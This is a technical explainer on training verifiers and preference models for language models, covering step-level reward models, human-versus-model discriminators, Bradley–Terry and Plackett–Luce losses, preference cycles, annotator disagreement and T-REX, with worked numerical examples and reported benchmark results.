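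The negative logarithm of this product is a sum of binary cross-entropy losses, with label 1 for every step before j and label 0 for step j. So the objective is the same as for whole solutions, applied once per step up to and including the first error.

The probability that a solution has no errors is the product of all the p_t. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, and replacing one with a step at 0.2 lowers the product to 0.17. The product also falls with length. Twenty steps at 0.98 give 0.67, so choosing solutions by this score favours short ones.

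In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used this product to choose among solutions to problems from MATH, a harder dataset than GSM8K. They paid people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or, for ambiguous steps, neutral. To make the labels more informative, they prioritised labelling solutions that their current verifier rated highly but whose final answers were wrong, since the verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each.

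Solutions chosen with the step verifier were correct on 78% of a 500-problem test set. An outcome verifier trained on more solutions did only slightly better than majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples per question, the step verifier scored 72.9%, the outcome verifier 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

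These verifiers had different training sets, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large step verifier in place of human labellers and trained on the same solutions with three kinds of label:

- step labels from the large verifier;
- one label per solution from the large verifier;
- one label per solution from checking the final answer.

Step labels produced the best verifier and answer checking the worst. The large verifier's whole-solution labels beat answer checking at least partly because answer checking counts lucky answers as correct solutions. Step labels did better still because they show where the error is. Lightman and colleagues caution that MATH may exaggerate the problem of lucky answers. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found similar final performance from step and outcome labels on grade-school problems, where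 solutions are shorter and the reasoning is easier.

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to produce them automatically. A common method has a model continue a partial solution several times from a given step, and labels that step with the share of continuations that reach the known answer. If six of eight do, the label is 0.75. This label can misjudge whether the step is correct, because a strong model may recover from a mistake and a weak one may fail after a good step. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, automatic step labels can still be worse than judgements by people or language models, although keeping only the labels on which different methods agree can help.

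*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) labels a step by how far it moves a model's probabilities towards the correct answer and away from a wrong one. This avoids sampling continuations and reduces the time and computation for labelling by more than 80%. The labels depend on what that model has already learned, so the method still needs a capable labeller.

A stronger model can also do the labelling. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro the reference answer and had it mark each step as valid or invalid, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on those marks. The smaller model writes a short rationale before each verdict. *PRISM* (2026) prompts a model to mark every step +1, 0 or −1, with no training. Its instructions also assign −1 to any later step that depends on a wrong one, unlike labelling schemes that stop at the first error.

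Language models prompted to act as judges can outperform trained verifiers. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Zheng and colleagues that existing step verifiers typically failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to critique each step.

### Two verifiers from 2026

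Proofs are a natural use for step labels, because they have no final answer to check. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) obtained labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A language model wrote each step of a proof in both ordinary language and Lean's formal language, without seeing whether Lean accepted the formal version. Steps before the first one that Lean rejected counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. A second model then tried to separate mathematical errors from errors in formal syntax. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, without human annotation.

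Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of cross-entropy to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to reason about a proof and then write a verdict on each step. Most of the reward for a flawed proof was the share of correct steps that the verifier accepted multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it rejected. If a proof contains both kinds of step, a verifier that gives every step the same verdict gets zero for this part of the reward. They also trained the same model in the same way on the human labels from Lightman's project, and prompted four commercial models to do the task. Each benchmark has its own accuracy measure, in per cent.

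| Benchmark | Untrained Qwen3-4B | Human labels | Lean labels | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 71.7–80.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 81.0–86.0 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 79.8–84.9 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 47.1–48.6 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 80.7–85.4 |

Training on the Lean labels worked better than training on the human labels on four of the five benchmarks, but clearly worse on ProcessBench. The largest lead was on LeanPRM-Bench, whose labels come from the same process as the Lean training data, so the leads of nine to ten points on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better evidence. Commercial models with no special training still scored far higher on those two.

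The negative labels were also noisy. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review samples of the data without seeing the labels. It disputed one of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. They removed the categories of error that were most often due to the formal language, but in the two largest categories they kept, Claude still judged 13 of 30 supposedly wrong steps to be sound. If Claude was right, the labels are less exact than Lean's checks, because a sound argument can fail the check when its formal version is badly written.

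Verifiers that judge whole solutions are also still used. Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, wanted one small enough for a phone. They added one linear layer and a sigmoid to the model that writes the answers, and trained the verifier with binary cross-entropy on 16 sampled solutions to each of about 7,300 questions. The verifier reuses the computation that produced the answer, so it adds little overhead.

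The system chooses an answer by weighted voting, with each solution's vote weighted by its probability of being correct. If three solutions give the answer 12 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and one gives 15 with probability 0.9, the system chooses 15, because 0.9 is more than the total of 0.7 for 12. This calculation needs scores with a fixed zero, which training on comparisons alone does not supply.

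On 500 MATH problems, a single answer without random sampling scored 71.0%. With two sampled solutions, ordinary voting scored 70.0% and voting weighted by the verifier scored 72.7%. Ordinary voting did worse because it cannot break a tie. With eight solutions, ordinary voting scored 77.5% and weighted voting 78.2%, so most of the improvement came from sampling more solutions, and the verifier added 0.7 percentage points.

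### Telling human text from model text

Sometimes a trainer has good examples but no labelled bad ones. Askell and colleagues point out that samples from a language model can serve as the bad examples. The trainer labels all human text 1 and all model text 0, without judging individual samples, and trains a discriminator to tell them apart.

In a given context, let P(t) be the probability that a human writes token t next, and P_model(t) the probability that the language model does. If half of the tokens in the training data come from each source, the share of occurrences of t that are human is

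D = ½P / (½P + ½P_model) = P / (P + P_model).

An ideal discriminator outputs this D, because cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the true share. The remaining share is 1 − D = P_model / (P + P_model). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that the token is human:

D / (1 − D) = P / P_model.

Multiplying both sides by P_model recovers the human distribution:

P = P_model × D / (1 − D).

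Suppose the language model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the discriminator outputs 0.8. The odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the human probability is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. As a check, 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. The odds D/(1 − D) equal e^r, where D is the discriminator's output and r is its score before the sigmoid. Adding r to the language model's log-probability therefore gives the human log-probability: log P = log P_model + r.

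The formula also shows why D alone is a poor way to rank text. Another token with a human probability of 0.009 and a model probability of 0.001 has a D of 0.9, higher than the 0.8 of the first token, although humans choose it far less often. D is high for tokens that the model uses too rarely, whether or not they are likely continuations.

Askell and colleagues tried both methods. They took passages from the pretraining data and left a third of them unchanged. They cut another third partway through and had a 13-billion-parameter model continue them, and the same model wrote the last third entirely. If the cuts are spread evenly along the passages, humans wrote half of the tokens, as the derivation assumes. They then trained discriminators with binary cross-entropy at every token.

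They tested the discriminators on Lambada, a task where a model must supply the final word of a passage. For each passage they sampled 100 answers and ranked them by the average probability that the tokens were human-written. The discriminators seemed able to recognise poor model text, but ranking by the original language model's log-probabilities worked much better. Combining the two with the formula above gave better rankings than the language model alone, as the theory predicts. Larger discriminators were more accurate overall but, oddly, less accurate just after a passage switched from human to model text.

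Even a perfect discriminator of this kind would only recover the distribution of human text, which is also the target of next-token training. A rude or mistaken human answer is still labelled 1. The method can correct a language model's failures to match its data, but the trainer must supply better examples to get output that is better than ordinary human text.

A discriminator can also guide the training of a policy. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) does this for simulated control tasks by alternating between two updates. One trains the discriminator to tell the policy's actions from an expert's, and the other uses reinforcement learning to make them harder to tell apart. The paper defines D as the probability that an action came from the policy, the reverse of the convention above. Ideally, training ends with D at ½ everywhere, when the policy reaches the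 same situations and takes the same actions as often as the expert. Because the policy trains in situations it reaches itself, the method addresses the compounding errors of ordinary imitation.

Ho and Ermon tested the adversarial method on nine tasks, and it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while ordinary imitation never exceeded 60%. On Reacher, another control task, ordinary imitation needed fewer demonstrations. The adversarial method also needed about as much practice in the simulator as training the expert by reinforcement learning had, whereas ordinary imitation needs none.

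## Ranked preference modelling: learning a score from comparisons

Binary labels cannot separate the Moon answers A and B, but a reader who sees the two side by side can pick A. Ranked preference modelling trains a model on choices like this one, so that better responses get higher scores. Annotators only pick winners, without giving scores, and they don't always agree. To learn scores from their choices, the trainer needs an assumption about how a response's score affects its chance of winning. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952.

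### The Bradley–Terry model

In its original form, the model gives each item a positive strength u, and item A beats item B with probability

P(A beats B) = u_A / (u_A + u_B).

An item three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, a later review, names food technology, marketing research and sports as the main fields of use. Language-model researchers usually work with the logarithm of the strength, r = log u, which turns the formula into

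P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

This is the same sigmoid function that turns a verifier's score into a probability, but here it applies to the gap between two scores.

Why should human choices follow this curve? Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive it from three assumptions:

1. Every response has a fixed utility r for its prompt.
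2. Each annotator misjudges that utility by some error b, and picks the response for which r + b is higher.
3. The difference between the errors on two responses follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero.

An annotator picks A over B when r_A + b_A > r_B + b_B, which is equivalent to b_B − b_A < r_A − r_B. If b_B − b_A follows a standard logistic distribution, this happens with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), which is the Bradley–Terry formula.

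The third assumption, that the difference between two responses' errors follows a logistic distribution, can hold for three responses at once. It does if each error independently follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with the same spread for every response. The assumption can look inconsistent because the error difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, and the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. But Sun and colleagues point out that these two differences are not independent, because both involve the error on B.

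The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had described comparisons in a similar way in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He supposed that each specimen, such as a sample of handwriting, sets off some process in the observer, and that a preference reflects a difference between two such processes. Modern versions of his model give the difference between the errors a Gaussian (normal) distribution. The choice of curve hardly matters for close pairs. If both models give A a 73% chance against B, and B the same chance against C, then A has an 88% chance against C under Bradley–Terry and 89% under Thurstone. The models differ more on lopsided pairs. When two responses are six such steps apart, the weaker one wins about once in 400 comparisons under Bradley–Terry, but about once in 9,000 under Thurstone. According to Sun and colleagues, people favour the logistic curve because it fits data better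 and is easier to work with.

Trainers can also use the formula without accepting the account of errors. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects other derivations. One defines a measure of how simple a model of pairwise comparisons is, and shows that Bradley–Terry scores highest on it under plausible constraints.

### The pairwise loss and its gradient

Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For a single comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the better response wins:

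−log [1 / (1 + e^(−(r_good − r_bad)))] = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good)).

Askell and colleagues used this pairwise loss. Its slope is −(1 − P) with respect to r_good and 1 − P with respect to r_bad, where P is the probability the model gives to the better response winning. Each comparison therefore pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down with equal strength, 1 − P, which is the probability the model gave to the wrong result.

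Suppose a preference model gives the Moon answers A, B, C and D scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Neighbouring answers are then 1 apart, A and C are 2 apart, and A and D are 3 apart. The table shows how the loss changes across these gaps, and when the model scores a pair equally or in the wrong order.

| Better score minus worse score | Probability that the better response wins | Loss | Strength of push |
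|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no effect on training, while a pair in the wrong order has a strong effect. Suppose the model ranks B and C in the wrong order, scoring B at 0 and C at 1. The comparison between them pushes B's score up with a strength of 0.73. B's win over D adds 0.27 and its loss to A subtracts 0.12, so B rises with a net strength of 0.88. C falls with the same strength. A rises and D falls with a strength of only 0.44 each, because they are already in the right places.

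Under Bradley–Terry, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap never exceeds 1 in size, however badly the model ranks a pair. With Thurstone's Gaussian curve, the gradient for a misranked pair would keep growing roughly in proportion to the gap. A wrong label on an obvious pair therefore distorts the learned scores less under Bradley–Terry.

The size of the gap depends on how much annotators disagree. If 73% of them prefer A to B, the upward and downward pushes balance when the model gives A a 73% chance, which is a gap of 1. If they all prefer A, there is no balance point. Widening the gap always lowers the loss a little, so the scores keep moving apart until training stops, though at a gap of 5 the push is only 0.007. A gap in a trained model's scores can be read as a winning probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its gaps match how often annotators choose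 each response. Askell and colleagues checked the calibration of their own preference models.

### Scoring responses that nobody has compared before

In sports, each team plays many matches. Sun and colleagues describe a similar case with language models, a public "arena" where people vote on anonymous answers from competing chatbots. The arena ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million votes, so each model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. Estimating N separate scores from randomly chosen pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, and the arena had far more than enough.

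In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. If annotators compare only A with B and C with D, we can't determine how A compares with C by fitting a separate score to each response. This method also can't score new responses.

The statistical remedy is almost as old as large-scale use of the model. In 1973 Springall let the log-strength of an item depend on its measured features, and the *Bradley Terry model* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives his version as a weighted sum, log u = Σ x_k β_k. The training program then estimates one weight β_k for each feature, however many items there are. A preference model does the same with features that the network works out for itself. Its scoring head computes r = w · h + b from the vector h at the end of the text, so the gap between two responses is

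r_good − r_bad = w · (h_good − h_bad).

The constant b cancels out. Each comparison is evidence about w and, through h, about the rest of the network. If correct explanations are preferred to confused ones in thousands of pairs about tides, rainbows and eclipses, the weights come to favour whatever the network uses to represent a correct explanation. A correct answer about the Moon then gets a higher score, even if it has never been compared with another answer.

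Sun and colleagues prove that the error in the predicted preferences shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate, provided that the true score is a sufficiently smooth function of the features and training gets close enough to the lowest possible loss. The theorem assumes that the features contain what the annotators care about.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two factors that determine how quickly the scores become reliable. The first is the margin, the true gap in score between the two responses in a pair. A small estimation error can reverse a small gap but not a large one. The second is connectivity, which is high when any two scoring functions that disagree about the test responses also disagree about the training pairs. Connectivity is low, for example, if both responses in every training pair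 are equally polite but the test responses differ in politeness. A function that rewards politeness and one that punishes it then fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine which one the model learns.

They measured both quantities on four public preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained a linear scoring head on 10,000 pairs, using fixed features from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and tested it on pairs from UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets.

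| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but beats the two datasets with low connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to subject matter, since HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety while UltraFeedback covers instructions of all kinds. It is hard to separate two causes with only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly beats HH-RLHF despite much lower connectivity. The test labels also came from another preference model, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that model.

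In a simulation with known scores, connectivity fell when the losing responses were nearly always terrible or nearly always excellent, and low connectivity went with poor accuracy. A trainer who compares good answers only with gibberish gets easy labels that teach the model little about choosing between two good answers.

### Longer rankings

The simplest way to use a longer ranking is to split it into all its pairs, which gives six pairs for the four Moon answers. But these pairs are not independent training examples. If the annotator misreads B and puts it last, the pairs B–C and B–D are both wrong for the same reason.

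The Plackett–Luce model treats the ranking as a single event. It imagines the annotator picking the best response from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage a response wins with a probability equal to its softmax share, e^r divided by the sum of e^r over the remaining responses. For the Moon answers with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, A comes first with probability 7.39/11.47 = 0.64. B then wins among the remaining three with probability 0.67, and C beats D with probability 0.73. The whole ranking has probability

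0.64 × 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.31,

and the loss is −log 0.31 ≈ 1.16. With only two responses there is one choice to make, and the formula is Bradley–Terry again.

Plackett–Luce assumes that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is on offer, a strong assumption that the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce stated as an axiom in 1959. It causes problems with near-duplicates. If B comes first 27% of the time when the set contains only A and B, adding a word-for-word copy of A with the same score lowers B's chance of coming first to 16%. Yet a second copy of A gives people who preferred B no reason to change their minds. Language models often produce several near-identical answers to one prompt, so this problem can arise in practice. Splitting the ranking into pairs avoids it, because B still has a 27% chance against each copy of A.

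### The missing zero point

The pairwise loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it, and no particular score separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. If annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, even adding a different constant for each prompt leaves the loss unchanged.

A result from Pukdee and colleagues makes it possible to calculate exactly what is lost. They prove that if the winner and the loser of each pair are independent draws for the same prompt, the data fit Bradley–Terry perfectly, and the score is

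r(y) = log [p_win(y) / p_lose(y)],

where p_win(y) is how often response y turns up among the winners and p_lose(y) how often among the losers. Askell and colleagues paired programs that passed their tests with programs that failed. Under random pairing, r is the log of how much more common a program is among passes than among failures. By Bayes' rule, a pointwise verifier learns the same quantity plus one more term:

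log-odds of passing = r(y) + log (passes / failures for this prompt).

The extra term is the difficulty of the prompt, which comparisons do not capture. A program with r = 1 has a 96% chance of passing if nine in ten programs for its prompt pass, but a 23% chance if only one in ten pass. No single cut-off on r could therefore separate acceptable programs from unacceptable ones across both prompts.

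A network might still learn something about which answers are acceptable, because the features that make one answer better than another are often those that make an answer acceptable. The trainer can check by labelling a modest number of responses and seeing whether one threshold works across prompts. Comparing responses to different prompts would also help put the scores on a common scale, and Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in keeping comparisons within a prompt. Even with a common scale, the trainer would still need labels to decide which score separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones.

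*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) criticises Bradley–Terry preference models for lacking a threshold and proposes a replacement. Its model gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The probability that the preferred response wins is the probability that its rating is higher when both ratings are drawn independently. Suppose that, on a three-point scale, the preferred response has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for ratings 1, 2 and 3, and its rival has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The preferred response wins with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.63.

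A fixed scale alone does not solve the problem. Training on this probability pushes winners towards the top rating and losers towards the bottom, so C would still rise by beating D. The method therefore adds labels of "good", "normal" or "bad", each of which confines a response to part of the scale. If C and D are both labelled bad, C can beat D only within the bottom part. Across four model sizes, these labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, and lowered it on a fourth, RewardBench, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. Small changes were expected because the benchmarks mostly test whether a model orders responses correctly, and they give little evidence of how well a threshold would work. The zero point came from the labels, which are pointwise evidence.

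### Preferences that go in circles

If A has a higher score than B, and B a higher score than C, then A must have a higher score than C. Human choices may not follow this rule. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that preferences can form a cycle when different qualities dominate different comparisons. For example, a reader might prefer X to Y because X is more accurate, Y to Z because Y is better organised, and Z to X because X seems far too long next to Z.

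A group's preferences can also form a cycle when no member's do. Suppose three annotators rank three responses as A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these proportions, the gaps r_A − r_B, r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A would each have to be log 2, about 0.69, but the three gaps always sum to zero. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) uses a three-response cycle like this as its standard example of data that violate the Bradley–Terry assumption.

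Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the pairwise loss gives the Bradley–Terry model whose predictions are closest to the true proportions, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. For the three annotators, that model gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, against 0.637 for a model that could predict two-thirds each time. Because the average depends on how often each pair appears, collecting twice as many comparisons of A with B would raise A's score above the others, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

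More data does not remove the error that arises when preferences do not fit Bradley–Terry. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of preferences, one that fitted the model and one that did not, and designed both to lead to the same best scores. After 131,072 comparisons, the scores were close to that target in both cases, but the average error in the predicted winning probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the preferences that fitted and 6.6 for those that did not. They also suggest that Bradley–Terry may be the wrong model for real data in which people make each good response by editing a bad one, because the winner and loser are then not independent draws.

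One way to address the problem is to drop the single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which represents each response as a list of numbers and computes a score s(y, y′) for each pair, with s(y, y′) = −s(y′, y). This permits cycles. For example, if A, B and C sit at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock on a clock face, and s is the sine of the clockwise angle from the first response to the second, then s = sin 120° ≈ 0.87 for A against B, B against C, and C against A. The sigmoid converts each of these scores into a 70% chance that the first response is preferred.

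The drawback is that there may no longer be a best response. In the clock example, a system choosing among the three responses has no highest score to pick. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* mentions a proposal by Munos and colleagues to treat training as a two-player game and aim for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the clock example, that policy picks each response a third of the time. Whether the added complexity is worthwhile depends on how common and how strong the cycles are. If the majorities in the example were 51% instead of two-thirds, predicting 50% would be off by only one percentage point.

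### Annotators who want different things

Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer a brief answer and 30% always prefer a detailed one. The model scores the brief answer 0.85 points higher, since log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. It would learn the same gap if all annotators preferred brevity but chose wrongly 30% of the time, so the gap doesn't show whether annotators disagree or make mistakes. A system that always answers briefly would suit everyone if the annotators were making mistakes, but if they disagree, it would consistently give 30% of users the answer they like less.

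The Bradley–Terry derivation encourages the mistake by calling every departure from the common utility an error. Thurstone was more careful in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, where he wrote that there can be no objective criterion for whether such a judgement is correct, and that the proportions in his law are only proportions of similar judgements. The objection applies where people differ in what they want, but on matters of fact, departures are often errors. If 30% of annotators choose C, the Earth's shadow explanation, over B, they have got the astronomy wrong, and averaging over many votes is a good way to cancel such mistakes.

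Collecting more pairs may not reveal which case applies. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise preferences cannot identify a mixture of annotator types, which requires rankings of at least three responses. For example, suppose half the people in one population rank three responses A–B–C and the other half rank them C–B–A, while in another population all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so the pairwise data are identical. Full rankings distinguish the two because nobody in the first population puts B first.

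This argument assumes that the trainer doesn't know who made which comparison. A trainer with that information can fit a separate model for each person. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) did this for simulated walking robots, using up to 100 scripted users who preferred different speeds and, in some tasks, different energy use or heights. They trained a Bradley–Terry model for each user on only that user's choices.

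Kim and Choi found that some users' scores, even when accurate, were much harder to train a robot on than others. They therefore trained on an easy user's score first and used the resulting behaviour as the starting point for a harder one. In the Hopper task with two kinds of taste and 12 users, this gave an average satisfaction of 0.328, compared with 0.175 when training separately for each user. Scripted users can answer any number of questions consistently, but real chatbot users may each supply only a handful of comparisons, in which case personal models must also learn from other people's data.

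*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses a rating scale to represent disagreement without a separate model for each annotator. A divisive response can have high probabilities for both the top and the bottom rating, which a single score can't express. But when the method compares two responses, it draws their ratings independently, so it ignores how each annotator's ratings of the two are related. Suppose half the annotators give a brief answer the top rating and a detailed one the bottom rating, and the other half do the reverse. The method predicts a tie half the time, although every annotator has a clear preference.

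### Can ranked failures point beyond the best of them?

Imitating mediocre examples does not reward a model for doing better than the best of them, but training on a score learned from comparisons might. If annotators rank three walking robots by speed, at 1, 2 and 3 kilometres an hour, a function that rises with speed fits the ranking. That function also gives a robot walking at 6 kilometres an hour a higher score than any of the three. A policy trained to raise the score could then learn to walk faster than the robots in the examples.

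*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea with a method called T-REX. It starts from a set of recorded attempts at a task, ranked from worst to best. A network scores each moment of a recording, and the total over the recording serves as r in the pairwise loss. To get more training pairs from a few recordings, T-REX compares short excerpts and assumes that the excerpt from the better recording is better. This is sometimes false, since a poor attempt can have good moments. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy to maximise the learned score. Christiano and colleagues had trained Atari players with the same loss in 2017, using thousands of comparisons that people supplied during training. T-REX uses only the initial ranking.

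For eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took recordings from 12 stages in the training of an ordinary game-playing program and ranked them by their true game scores. The T-REX network was given the screen with the score and number of lives blanked out. They compared T-REX with behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), which copies the recordings without data on which buttons the player pressed, and with GAIL, Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation method.

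| Game | Best recording | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best recording in seven of the eight games, and more than doubled its score in four. BCO scored below the average recording in every game. These figures slightly overstate T-REX's typical performance, because they come from the best of three training runs. T-REX also went on to practise in the game for 50 million frames while BCO only copied, so learning a score wasn't the only difference between the methods.

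Brown and colleagues tested whether the learned scores extended beyond the recordings by comparing them with true game scores on much better play that the network had never seen. The two agreed well in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, but less well in the other three games. In Hero, the trained policy scored no points. In Pong, the learned score favoured long games without a clear winner, so the policy outscored the losing recordings but did not win. In Q*bert, the policy learned to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which never happens in the recordings. This earned real points, so the policy made the largest gain in the table even though its learned score extrapolated poorly.

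T-REX clearly outperformed the demonstrations in every test with the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Hopper. With Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the learned score tracked the true score less closely, and in one of the two tests the policy did worse than its best demonstration.

The ranking alone can't guarantee a good result outside the range of the ranked examples. A function that rises with speed up to 3.5 kilometres an hour and then falls fits the three walking robots just as well as one that rises for ever. Extrapolation works if the network happens to continue the trend and the trend holds, as it does in games where more points are always better. Many qualities of text don't keep making it better as they increase. Readers who prefer 100-word answers about the Moon to 50-word ones, and 50-word answers to 20-word ones, won't necessarily like 5,000 words best.

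The method worked fairly well with imperfect rankings. With Hopper, performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues also hired people online to watch pairs of Atari recordings and choose the better player, with six votes per pair. The majority was right on only 63 to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, yet T-REX still outperformed the recordings in five of the eight games. For the robots, they also tried ranking the recordings by date, assuming that a learner improves with practice, and most results were comparable to those with the true ranking.

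## The 2021 experiments that compared the three objectives

Brown and colleagues' Atari experiments showed that a score learned from rankings can lead to better play than imitation. In 2021 Askell and colleagues ran a broader comparison on text and code to find out when discriminators outperform imitation and how the difference changes with model size. They used language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. They classed six of their nine tasks as binary and three as ranked.

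| Task | Class | What the model has to judge | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Correctness | binary | whether a Python function passes its tests | top-ranked sample is correct |
| Lambada | binary | the last word of a passage | top-ranked sample is correct |
| Commonsense Morality | binary | whether an action is morally acceptable | single items |
| Deontology | binary | whether a claim about duties or permissions is reasonable | whole groups of items |
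| Justice | binary | whether a claim about fairness or desert is reasonable | whole groups of items |
| Virtue | binary | whether a character shows a given trait | whole groups of items |
| Learn to Summarize | ranked | which of two summaries trained workers preferred | pairs |
| HellaSwag | ranked | the most sensible continuation of an event | multiple choice |
| Utilitarianism | ranked | which of two similar scenarios is more pleasant | pairs |

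Five of the nine tasks (Commonsense Morality, Deontology, Justice, Virtue and Utilitarianism) belong to a single collection called Ethics. The binary and ranked results therefore each come from three independent sources of data.

Every task supplied pairs of sequences, one good and one bad. In the four binary Ethics tasks, both sequences had the same text, but one ended with the right label and the other with the wrong one. In the ranked tasks, the sequences were two different texts, such as two summaries of one article. The imitation models trained on only the good sequences, and the discriminators trained on both with the pairwise loss. At test time, the imitation models ranked sequences by average log-probability per token, and the discriminators ranked them by score.

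Learn to Summarize was the largest of the human-judged sets, with 64,000 training pairs and 29,000 test pairs. For HellaSwag, Askell and colleagues paired each correct ending with one randomly chosen wrong ending. They note that training on all the options at once might have worked better.

### Choosing among 100 programs

Code Correctness needed the most elaborate procedure. Askell and colleagues collected about 500,000 Python functions from public GitHub repositories, each with tests that ran at least half of its lines. They deleted the body of every function, leaving only its opening line and docstring, a short description of what the function does. Models of up to 13 billion parameters then wrote eight versions of each function, and the researchers used the tests to sort these into correct and incorrect versions. The training pairs contained no human-written code, because a discriminator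 might otherwise have learned to recognise human code and ignored whether it worked.

For each function in the test set, a model wrote 100 versions. An imitation model and a discriminator of the same size as the writer then ranked the same 100 programs. Askell and colleagues asked how often the top-ranked program would be correct if the rankers had only k candidates to choose from. Drawing new sets of k programs would be wasteful, so they calculated the answer from the full ranking. When k programs come at random from a pool of N, the program in place i is the best-ranked of them with probability

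C(N − i, k − 1) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate for one function is the sum of these probabilities over the correct programs, and the final figure is the average over all functions.

Suppose each function has only four programs, two of them correct. The table shows the estimate for two rankings of the programs from best to worst.

| Ranking | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
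|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, wrong, wrong | 50% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| wrong, right, right, wrong | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 67% | 63% | 50% |

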